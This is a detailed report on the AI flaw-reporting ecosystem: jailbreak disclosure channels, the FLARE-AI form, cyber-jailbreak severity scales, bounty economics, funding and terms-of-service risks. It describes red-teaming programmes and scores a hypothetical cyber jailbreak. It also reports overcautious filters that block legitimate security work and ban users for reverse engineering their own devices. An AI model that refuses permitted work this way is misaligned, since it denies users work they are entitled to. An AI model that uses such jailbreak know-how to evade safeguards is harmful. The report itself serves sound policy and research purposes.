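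Repairing a confirmed jailbreak usually means blocking some harmless requests too, as Anthropic explains in its account of the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5. The filters sort requests into four categories, from those that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, to routine defensive work, such as fixing a known bug. They can't separate the categories perfectly, so Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by blocking requests that don't look clearly safe. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also expects to block penetration testing and red teaming on Fable 5, even by legitimate security professionals, until it has better ways to recognise them.

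People disagree about how long a repair should take. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims may be true, since blocking a known technique is easier than removing the weakness behind it. Either way, the developer sets the timetable. Even FAR.AI, a nonprofit run by Gleave that tests unreleased models for many of the large developers, has no guarantee that a developer will act on its findings.

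The second company's model may still be vulnerable. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Until they do, a finder who wants both models repaired may need to report the flaw to both companies.

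The last step is publication, often in a database. Four of the 12 systems are public databases that accept reports about any company's products:

- The AI Incident Database takes incidents as well as flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone, and it accepts anonymous reports.
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, concentrates on vulnerabilities and hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an incident.
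- The AIAAIC Repository accepts all of these and has developed its own classification of harms.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has a similarly broad scope and another classification of harms.

A database entry can remain available after the developer loses interest in the flaw, and it lets outsiders look for patterns across companies. But of the four databases, only the OECD's monitor coordinates with other organisations, so filing an entry in one of the other three does not replace telling the developer. The databases also classify entries differently, which makes their figures hard to combine.

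### What the companies accept

Whether our volunteer has anywhere to report her jailbreak depends on the company and the jailbreak's subject. The table combines Longpre and colleagues' survey with the programme terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote.

| Programme | What it accepts | Main limits | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks (on the bug bounty platform HackerOne) | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unblock help with cyberattacks | Only cybersecurity; tricks that merely reveal the model's standing instructions don't count | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic; the finder may also tell other developers |
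| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic must accept the applicant, who signs a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks on the same subjects | OpenAI must accept the applicant, who signs a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without OpenAI's express consent; the agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
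| OpenAI, security programme (on Bugcrowd) | Security vulnerabilities | Only OpenAI's systems; no anonymous reports | Public disclosure possible |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Harmful content goes to other channels | Public disclosure possible |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Flaws in any company's systems | No anonymous reports | Public disclosure possible |

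Anthropic treats finders differently in its two programmes. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing anything, while someone who finds a way to extract weapons advice may have to stay silent indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon reported.

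The subject matter may also explain some of the secrecy, because a recipe for a chemical weapon is still dangerous after the developer has repaired the model. That is a good reason to keep the recipe secret, but it doesn't justify hiding that the safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly would let a company keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers. The present agreements don't make clear whether a finder may warn other companies when a jailbreak also works on their models.

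Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. The pair tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button under each answer and a form for reporting unlawful content. They received no acknowledgement after using the button, and Google states on the form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option let them explain how a jailbreak works, which a developer needs to know to block the technique and not just one answer.

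0DIN suits our volunteer better in one respect, because it accepts reports about any company's models. It also has its own severity score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a "blast radius", which increases with the number of models and companies that a jailbreak affects, so a weakness in ten models counts for more than the same weakness in one. A developer that grades only its own product could easily miss that other models share a weakness.

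### One form for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that Longpre also led, argued that AI needs a reporting system like the one software security has. It called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Its reasoning, similar to CSET's, is that a developer can't find every serious flaw itself.

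FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues designed it around five problems they had found in the 12 existing systems:

1. Finders can't easily discover the right channel or learn how it works.
2. Each system has its own scope and its own way of classifying flaws.
3. Forms collect inconsistent information and often miss what recipients need for triage.
4. Recipients seldom share reports, so finders have to notify everyone themselves.
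5. Few systems give guidance about material that is illegal even to possess.

During the consultation, finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail. The compromise form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the answers. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third question stops the normal submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

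Our volunteer would answer no, yes and no, and would then see questions about malicious use. A parent whose child fell ill after the pharmacy chatbot gave the wrong dose in Polish would answer yes, no and no, and would skip the questions about attackers. FLARE-AI would accept both reports because it covers every kind of flaw and incident.

Finders can download the finished report and send it themselves, or ask FLARE-AI to send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it straight into their existing systems. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, because a store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers and finders may be more willing to use a service that leaves them in control.

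CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face helped to build the network, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. It was released publicly in July 2026. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage. Security researchers tested prototypes of the reporting form by filing real flaws they had found earlier, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. These tests improved the form but can't show whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave for later research. They also acknowledge that they mainly consulted organisations in North America and Europe.

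A single form can get the report to the right people, but they still have to decide what to repair first.

### Two scales for ranking jailbreaks

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to describe how serious a security hole is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed an industry-wide equivalent for jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, when it announced Fable 5's return. Anthropic then published an early draft, written with feedback from industry partners and the government. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework. The two frameworks are very similar, and both cover only cyber jailbreaks.

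| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
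| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it couldn't confirm that the company contributed to the second document. The Forum advises against relying on its framework yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026, a date also given in Kumari's *Explained*.

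In both, capability gain matters most. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with zero gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level. The developer may not lower that level but may raise it, for example if one of the outputs is alarming in itself, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open finding. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

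The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while deployment and discovery make up likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero under its ordinary policies and security ratings.

The two scales define the highest score for capability gain differently. Anthropic gives its maximum of 4 to a jailbreak that produces work at the level of a human expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The Forum gives its maximum of 3 when the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The two standards would give matching results for a very capable model. But a weak model could lose all its safeguards and still be less useful to a criminal than a free tool, so the Forum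 needs to make clear that the comparison with existing tools comes first.

### Scoring the volunteer's jailbreak

We can score our volunteer's finding on the Forum's scale. The descriptions of 0 and 3 are from Tom's Hardware, and the scores in between are judgements that another grader might dispute.

1. *Capability gain: 2.* The jailbroken model finds some weak points that free models and scanning tools miss, but it does noticeably worse than the same model without safeguards.
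2. *Capability scope: 3.* The technique works, without any redesign, for two unrelated tasks: finding weak points and writing malware.
3. *Ease of deployment: 0.* Someone who knows language models well has to correct the model at every stage.
4. *Ease of discovery: 1.* She needed several weeks of evenings to find it, but only an ordinary account and no special equipment.

Adding a severity of 5 out of 6 to a likelihood of 1 out of 6 gives a total of 6 out of 12. The flaw is serious, but few people can exploit it at the moment. The score can change quickly even if the model stays the same.

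| | When she reports it | After someone posts a version that novices can use | After free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 6 | 11 | 9, but the zero for gain overrides it |

The total nearly doubles in the second column, which is a reason to repair the flaw before it leaks. But a gain of 2 would still limit the final rating. In the third column, an attacker no longer needs the jailbreak.

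Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it today would score CJS-0.

Anthropic's draft would score one part of the volunteer's report differently, giving zero for discoverability to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This makes sense as an estimate of immediate danger, since criminals can't use a technique they don't have. But if a company based rewards on severity, the volunteer would earn a smaller reward for responsibly keeping the technique confidential. Someone else might also discover it independently soon. The Forum's criterion, as Tom's Hardware describes it, is a better guide to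 that risk because it depends on the money, access and equipment that discovery requires.

### Harms without an attacker

Neither scale helps rank the pharmacy chatbot's mistake in Polish. Nobody attacks the chatbot, and a wrong dose gives a criminal no new capability, so the error would score zero for capability gain even if it put a child in hospital. The scales are equally unhelpful for a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, or one that gives worse career advice to people with foreign names.

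These frameworks are for cyber jailbreaks, so they shouldn't be expected to rank every harm. But a company may assign its engineers to the problems that have scores and leave other reports in a general inbox. CDT (2024) raised a related objection to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The draft dealt with deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images, and set aside bias, discrimination and invented information. CDT argued that these problems overlap with misuse, since a malicious user can exploit a model's biases, or jailbreak it, to spread harmful stereotypes.

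Under CDT's argument, a scale for misuse would cover some discrimination but not the pharmacy chatbot's error, which involves no malice. Ranking such errors would require other questions, such as how many people are likely to see the wrong answer, how badly it could hurt them, and whether they would notice in time. The chatbot's error is serious on the last two counts, because a worried parent may act on a dose at once and have no reason to doubt it.

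A single severity score might mislead. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity assessments to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. A slight bias in a hiring tool may barely reduce any one applicant's chances but still shut thousands of people out of jobs, while a chatbot that encourages one person's suicidal thoughts may have no measurable effect on society. Ranking one above the other is partly a moral decision, which an engineer triaging reports isn't in a good position to make.

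### Who should do the grading

Developers usually grade reports about their own products, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a finding one developer considers critical may hardly interest another. Gleave has seen developers contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings.

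Letting the developer assess a jailbreak first has practical advantages. The developer can run the jailbreak hundreds of times, check its logs for other people using it, and compare the result with the same model's performance without safeguards, as the Forum's scale requires. An outsider with an ordinary account can do only some of this. The developer also has to start the repair, and should do so without waiting for a committee.

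Publishing the criteria helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, nobody may lower the provisional level, but the developer chooses the scores that produce it, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A grader who wants a low rating need only decide that other tools could have done the same thing, which outsiders may find hard to check. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* objects more broadly that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with the company that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor.

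Independent measurements can show whether a company's grades are believable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's test of four leading models under identical conditions, which estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If a developer calls every report minor while its model is among the cheapest to break, there is reason to doubt its grades. FAR.AI would probably gain work from a system that relied more on outside graders, so other groups should repeat its measurements.

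Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal a company's grading of their findings to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to approve the decision, and it would appear in published statistics. The company would keep the final say, but persistent undergrading would be visible. Any company could adopt this process without waiting for its competitors.

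The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected developer and the relevant governments, and help people publish their findings after a fix. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated software repairs among competing companies since 1988. No single company can suppress a finding reported to CERT/CC. The clearinghouse would need specialists who can judge whether a model's weapons advice would work. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would also have to hold reports of unrepaired jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft.

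## Who pays, and what the money changes

Checking whether a jailbroken model's weapons advice would work takes a specialist, who will expect a salary. Most people who find jailbreaks are unpaid or work for a small chance of a prize. A few receive grants, and one project that relies on volunteers' votes has become a company worth billions of dollars.

### Bounties and prizes

OpenAI has changed its rewards for biological jailbreaks several times. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several different jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but required the universal jailbreak to cover only five questions. It dropped the $10,000 prize,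 and any other awards were smaller and at OpenAI's discretion.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It didn't say whether a second finder would also earn the full amount.

Competitions spread smaller sums over more people. The prize pool in each of Gray Swan's two contests averaged about $86 per entrant. The sponsors paid roughly $2.80 in prizes for each successful attack in the first contest and $4.60 in the second. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in the public test of its filters, or about $160 per participant. OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge offered a far larger total of $500,000. These averages show what the sponsors got for their prize money, but a typical entrant probably earned nothing. The averages also exclude the cost of running the models and judging the results.

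### What a bounty is worth as a wage

A tester who expects 40 hours of work to give her a 2% chance of winning a $20,000 bounty has an expected payment of $400, or $10 an hour, but a 98% chance of earning nothing. If she worked on one such bounty a week for 50 weeks, with the same independent chance each time, she would earn $20,000 on average but have a 36% chance of earning nothing all year.

Competition lowers the expected pay further when only the first finder gets paid. If 100 people each spend 40 hours on the same bounty, with a 2% chance each, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) that at least one succeeds. The company can then expect to pay about $17,300 for 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about $4.30 an hour. The first-finder rule also discourages entrants from sharing ideas, which is how jailbreakers on Discord and Twitter have made much of their progress.

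A professional who could otherwise earn $100 an hour would need a 20% chance of success to break even on the $20,000 bounty, or 8% on a $50,000 one. Some experts may have odds that good. Otherwise the work suits people with another income and free evenings, students, people living where $10 an hour is a good wage, and those who would do it for fun anyway. Some will accept poor odds because they hope a success will lead to a job. A confidential bounty is less useful to them, because the winner can't show the work to other employers or get public credit for it.

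Bounties with a high, fixed pass mark reward severe flaws that someone can demonstrate on demand. A tester whose jailbreak works on only four of five required questions can hope for a discretionary award or keep working unpaid. Nobody pays for a careful record of failed attempts, although outsiders need one to estimate how often a jailbreak works. A bounty for biological jailbreaks also doesn't cover other kinds of error, such as a parent's discovery that a pharmacy chatbot gets children's doses wrong.

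### Grants and free access

A grant can pay for time before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. The best-documented grant to a jailbreaker went to Pliny the Liberator. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) lists him among the recipients of grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The same batch included Janus, another pseudonymous experimenter with language models, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which makes tests of reasoning. The firm didn't disclose how much any of them received.

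These are gifts, so a16z doesn't acquire a share of the recipient's work. When a16z started the programme, it argued in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* that people who build open AI projects often lack the resources to finish or maintain them. Volunteer testers have the same difficulty, because they need to rerun a benchmark whenever a company releases a new model.

Testers can also seek money from charitable funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes large grants to organisations, while the Long-Term Future Fund and the funding platform Manifund also support individuals and small projects. An established organisation such as METR can raise far more than a lone tester.

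Governments also give grants. The UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund is better suited to researchers with a plan for studying a security threat than to someone who runs into a fault at home.

Developers sometimes pay testers with credits for using their models, as OpenAI does with some outside assessors. Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they help a tester who needs to repeat an attack thousands of times. But testers can't use them for living expenses, or use OpenAI's credits to check whether a competitor's model has the same flaw.

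### How Arena became a business

Arena has gone furthest from volunteer project to business. It collects its users' preferences and sells the aggregated results to AI companies. Sacra's analyst profile, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, compares it to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences.

The dates and sums in the table come from Sacra, Arena's announcement of its January funding (LMArena, 2026), and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Annualised revenue is what the company would earn in a year at its current rate.

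| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, start the project |
| April 2025 | The project becomes a company |
| May 2025 | Investors put in $100 million, led by a16z and the University of California's investment office |
| September 2025 | Arena starts selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses |
| January 2026 | Investors add $150 million and value the company at $1.7 billion; annualised revenue had passed $30 million the month before |
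| June 2026 | Annualised revenue reaches $100 million |
| Autumn 2026 | Investors add $200 million and value the company at $3.1 billion |

The voters don't receive any of this money. Arena had about 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, by Sacra's count, so an equal share of that month's revenue would have been roughly 83 cents each. Visitors can use leading models for free, which seems a fair exchange for someone who wanted an answer anyway. It is less fair to someone who votes to contribute to a public measurement, because paying developers get a much more detailed analysis of the votes than the public does.

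Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a smaller site with the same arrangement as Arena. The site has about 5.3 million users and ten employees. Its public product is free, and most of its revenue comes from selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers.

When LMArena became a company, it promised always to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space". Yet by January 2026 the companies using its evaluations included OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it ranks. That autumn it went further, saying that the world needed a neutral third party to measure the safety of AI and that Arena was taking on that role (Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*).

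There is no good evidence that customers buy better positions. The dispute over private testing concerns contests up to April 2025, months before Arena had a commercial product, so sales of evaluations can't have caused the problem. Arena's dependence on developers for new models may have contributed, but it would have depended on them as a university project too.

Several OpenAI models lead Arena's preliminary alignment ranking, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions, while Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. OpenAI is an Arena customer, which might make some readers suspicious of this result, but Anthropic may be a customer too, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second in Arena's overall ranking in October. Such suspicions would be easier to check if Arena published how much each developer it ranks pays it.

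### What the government institutes have to spend

The UK AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. DSIT, the department responsible for it, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, though CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* doesn't give the period it covers. If the government spread the new money evenly over the four years from 2026/27, the institute would have £90 million a year.

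The same package includes a separate biosecurity initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits don't go to the UK AISI, but the government will depend on the two companies' models for part of its biosecurity work while the institute tests those companies' models.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money came out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, NIST, as members of Congress noted in ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In *NIST Budget Update* (2026), NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal presented a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million, slightly above FedScoop's figure, to $28 million in fiscal 2027,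 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%.

Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would make CAISI permanent with $20 million a year, thinks the center needs close to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, and the Senate's spending bill for NIST was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026)).

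The sums in the next table cover different periods and purposes, so they are useful only for a sense of scale.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's main reward for a biological jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Prizes in Gray Swan's first competition | $171,800 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| METR, commitments over six months | about $71 million |
| UK AISI, planned for 2026/27 before the increase | £60 million (about $80 million) |
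| Arena, annualised revenue in June 2026 | $100 million |
| Anthropic, operating expenses in the year before the UK announcement | over $12 billion |

OpenAI's gpt-oss prize fund alone equalled a twentieth of CAISI's annual budget. Public institutes also compete with AI companies for staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to CAISI for temporary "tours of duty", which would bring in expertise, but some testers would expect to return to the companies whose models they had examined.

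### How payment changes a test

A sponsor first influences a test by deciding what to pay for. OpenAI's biological bounty gives specialists a reason to spend weeks on one kind of jailbreak, but not to check whether the same model handles a frightened patient badly. This is a sensible way to get evidence about biological weapons, but it becomes a problem when most of the money available to outsiders comes from developers who want evidence about the same few dangers.

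Paid programmes also affect when people test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but testing under the bounty began on 16 September, when any flaw was already in a product people were using. In 2026 the company stopped accepting jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 after 27 July and told testers to move on to GPT-5.6. Breaking the older model could then no longer win the reward, even if plenty of customers were still using it. A tester who finds a flaw between two programmes has a reason to save it for the next one, although waiting leaves the flaw unrepaired and risks losing the prize to someone else.

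Confidentiality has a more direct effect. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers all communications as well as the findings. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published for professional assessors, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an assessor who thought them unfair couldn't show them to anyone without permission. Another excerpt lifts most restrictions two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time for an AI model, so a warning published then would mostly be of historical interest.

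A tester who refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer if it controls access, because anyone who wants to examine the next unreleased model needs an invitation. A volunteer who uses the public version has much less to lose by criticizing the product.

### Whether payment captures critics

Bak-Coleman argues that no standard can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, which is one form of the argument that paying critics compromises their independence. The non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise are firmer evidence, because they prevent testers from disclosing the flaws they find, whatever they think of the company.

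Evidence that money changes testers' opinions is weaker. Gleave is a counterexample, since FAR.AI works for many large developers and he still co-wrote a public attack on how they handle jailbreak reports. But one outspoken evaluator doesn't show how many others kept quiet, because the public never sees criticism that people withhold.

Pliny's grant doesn't look like capture either. He was already publishing jailbreaks and calling filters futile in 2024, a year before a16z announced the grant. But a funder can influence a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whose work continues. When a16z announced its first grants, it listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the valuable projects in open AI. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* criticised the firm for supporting a model that would readily explain suicide methods and outline how to round up minorities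 for deportation. A foundation worried about dangerous answers would presumably have funded people with different opinions, giving them the time to test.

### What payment buys

OpenAI argues that good outside assessment needs expertise, rigorous methods and stable funding. It buys such assessments, so it would be expected to defend paying for them, but Gray Swan's first competition independently supports the point. The sponsors got about 1.8 million logged attempts for less than ten cents each in prize money, whereas few of the unpaid jailbreakers of 2022 kept proper records.

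Prizes attracted the entrants, but the evidence was usable because Gray Swan set the tasks, kept the logs and arranged the judging. The entrants also heavily subsidised the testing. If an average attempt took only one minute, they worked a total of 30,000 hours for about $5.70 an hour. Hiring testers for those hours at $50 an hour would have cost $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's annual budget. Many entrants surely enjoyed themselves, and some wanted the practice, so they weren't necessarily exploited. But a sponsor shouldn't assume that people will keep doing so much skilled work for so little pay.

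### Public and pooled funding

Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its arrangement with Accenture. Kratsios and Obernolte want more money for CAISI mainly so it can do more testing, but a larger budget would also let it commission work from people who don't want a developer's money.

Public funding removes a tester's financial dependence on the developer, but it brings political pressure. NIST justified its request for CAISI partly by promising to promote worldwide adoption of American AI and American dominance over foreign competitors. An agency with that task may find it awkward to publish evidence that a leading American model is unsafe. Political pressure may also explain why the CAMLIS report remains unpublished.

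A pooled fund could avoid some of this. Developers would pay contributions fixed in advance, and an independent board would choose the testers, so no company could reward a friendly tester with another contract. If no law made payment compulsory, the industry as a whole could still threaten to stop contributing. Small developers might also object to paying for tests that mostly concern the largest models.

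For individual testers, the right to publish probably matters more than the source of the money. A tester who takes $50,000 from OpenAI but may describe the flaw once it is fixed would be freer than one whose government grant lets a ministry withhold the report. Sponsors could also pay for some of the hours worked, as well as for successful results. This would let more people take part and give them a reason to record failed attempts, although the sponsor would have to check that applicants were really working.

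### Whether volunteers replace paid staff

Free testing hasn't visibly displaced paid work on AI models. Sacra puts the annualised revenue of Mercor, which supplies AI companies with paid experts, at $2 billion in June 2026, and that of Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, at $1.5 billion, up 97% on the year before. Arena earned a small fraction of that. The comparison is rough, because Mercor and Scale do much more than testing, but developers clearly still pay for human judgement even though millions of people offer it for free.

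Volunteers cannot take over the tests that need special access, such as those on unreleased models, and their findings create work for other people. Entrants in Gray Swan's second competition produced 8,648 successful attacks. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 1,440 hours, or 36 full-time weeks, not counting repairs. Software can do some of the checking, but specialists still have to decide whether the dangerous answers are accurate. If a government cut its institute's staff because the public tests models for free, fewer people would be available to review what the public finds.

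## Account bans, legal risk and proposals for protection

Developers benefit from what volunteers find, but their terms of service forbid much of the testing. Someone who tests an AI system without an invitation may lose their account, face a civil claim or be prosecuted for what the model produced. Account bans are the most common of these consequences. There appears to be no public record of anyone being sued or prosecuted for testing a chatbot in good faith, although both are legally possible.

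### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. Read literally, the first phrase would cover a parent who asks ChatGPT a dozen questions about children's medicines to see whether the answers are safe. OpenAI is unlikely to ban that parent, but the wording would allow it to.

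The same policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits that mostly concern training rival models. A hobbyist who ranks models on puzzles therefore seems safe. Someone who measures how readily a model encourages delusions, as Paech does with Spiral-Bench, is less clearly safe, because that is both a benchmark and a safety test. The training limits also forbid using an OpenAI model's outputs as scores or rankings to train a substitute model, even if the scores originally came from an evaluation. This could affect a volunteer who uses an OpenAI model as a grader and publishes the grades, because the volunteer can't control who trains on them.

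OpenAI's general terms also ban bypassing its safety measures, extracting answers automatically, and reverse engineering its services (taking them apart to learn how they work). An auditor who wants to send thousands of queries has to use the paid programming interface, and the 2025 agreement for those customers contained similar bans. The ban on reverse engineering covers OpenAI's own models and systems, but doesn't forbid customers from using those models to reverse engineer something else.

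Other large developers allow jailbreaking only by people they have approved. In late 2025, Anthropic's usage policy required prior authorization for bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output. Google's terms allowed jailbreaking only in its own safety and bug-testing programmes, and xAI's terms allowed it only for official red teamers and others with xAI's permission. Anthropic and Google also restricted reverse engineering of their services, except where the law protects it.

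*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these four companies and DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five prohibited abusing the platform, which often covered breaching guardrails and getting around a ban. Google's rules were spread over several documents, which could make it hard for testers to tell which ones applied to them. The companies also change their terms at irregular intervals. A dispute with xAI would go to Texas and one with DeepSeek to Hangzhou, which makes it expensive for a volunteer elsewhere to contest anything. Testers of the pharmacy chatbot would also have to consider the chain's own terms.

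### How accounts get closed

Companies rely heavily on automated filters to enforce these rules, and the filters can misclassify what a tester is doing. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that in September 2024, OpenAI warned people who asked its o1-preview model about its hidden reasoning that they could lose access to the model. According to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside got a warning for telling the model *not* to mention its "reasoning trace". If his account is correct, the system flagged the phrase without taking into account the meaning of the sentence.

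In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help reverse engineer their own Samsung television's software and find out what data it collected. OpenAI closed the account on 23 October, about two days after log4j started posting the results. This is the most widely reported recent ban, although log4j wasn't testing an AI model. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), the company's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, named no specific activity and included an appeal button.

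According to log4j, they had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, only to reverse engineer software on their own machine. They said the ban cost them about $500. In Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j blames the ban on a primitive classifier, a program that sorts activity into permitted and suspicious.

By 28 October, OpenAI had not said which activity it had flagged, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức. The fullest report, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), quotes a post by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer. Gogineni wrote that the blocks on reverse engineering were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were allowed to do such work, and that a fix was coming. His post is evidence that OpenAI's filters were making mistakes, but it doesn't establish that log4j's ban was one of them. *Codex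 and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the post to 26 October and adds that OpenAI hadn't said how many accounts it had closed or whether it would restore them.

Koebler also argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from their customers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* finds no evidence that work on televisions triggered the restrictions, despite the timing. Another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after asking Codex to review the security of their own code, which suggests an overcautious filter more than an effort to protect Samsung.

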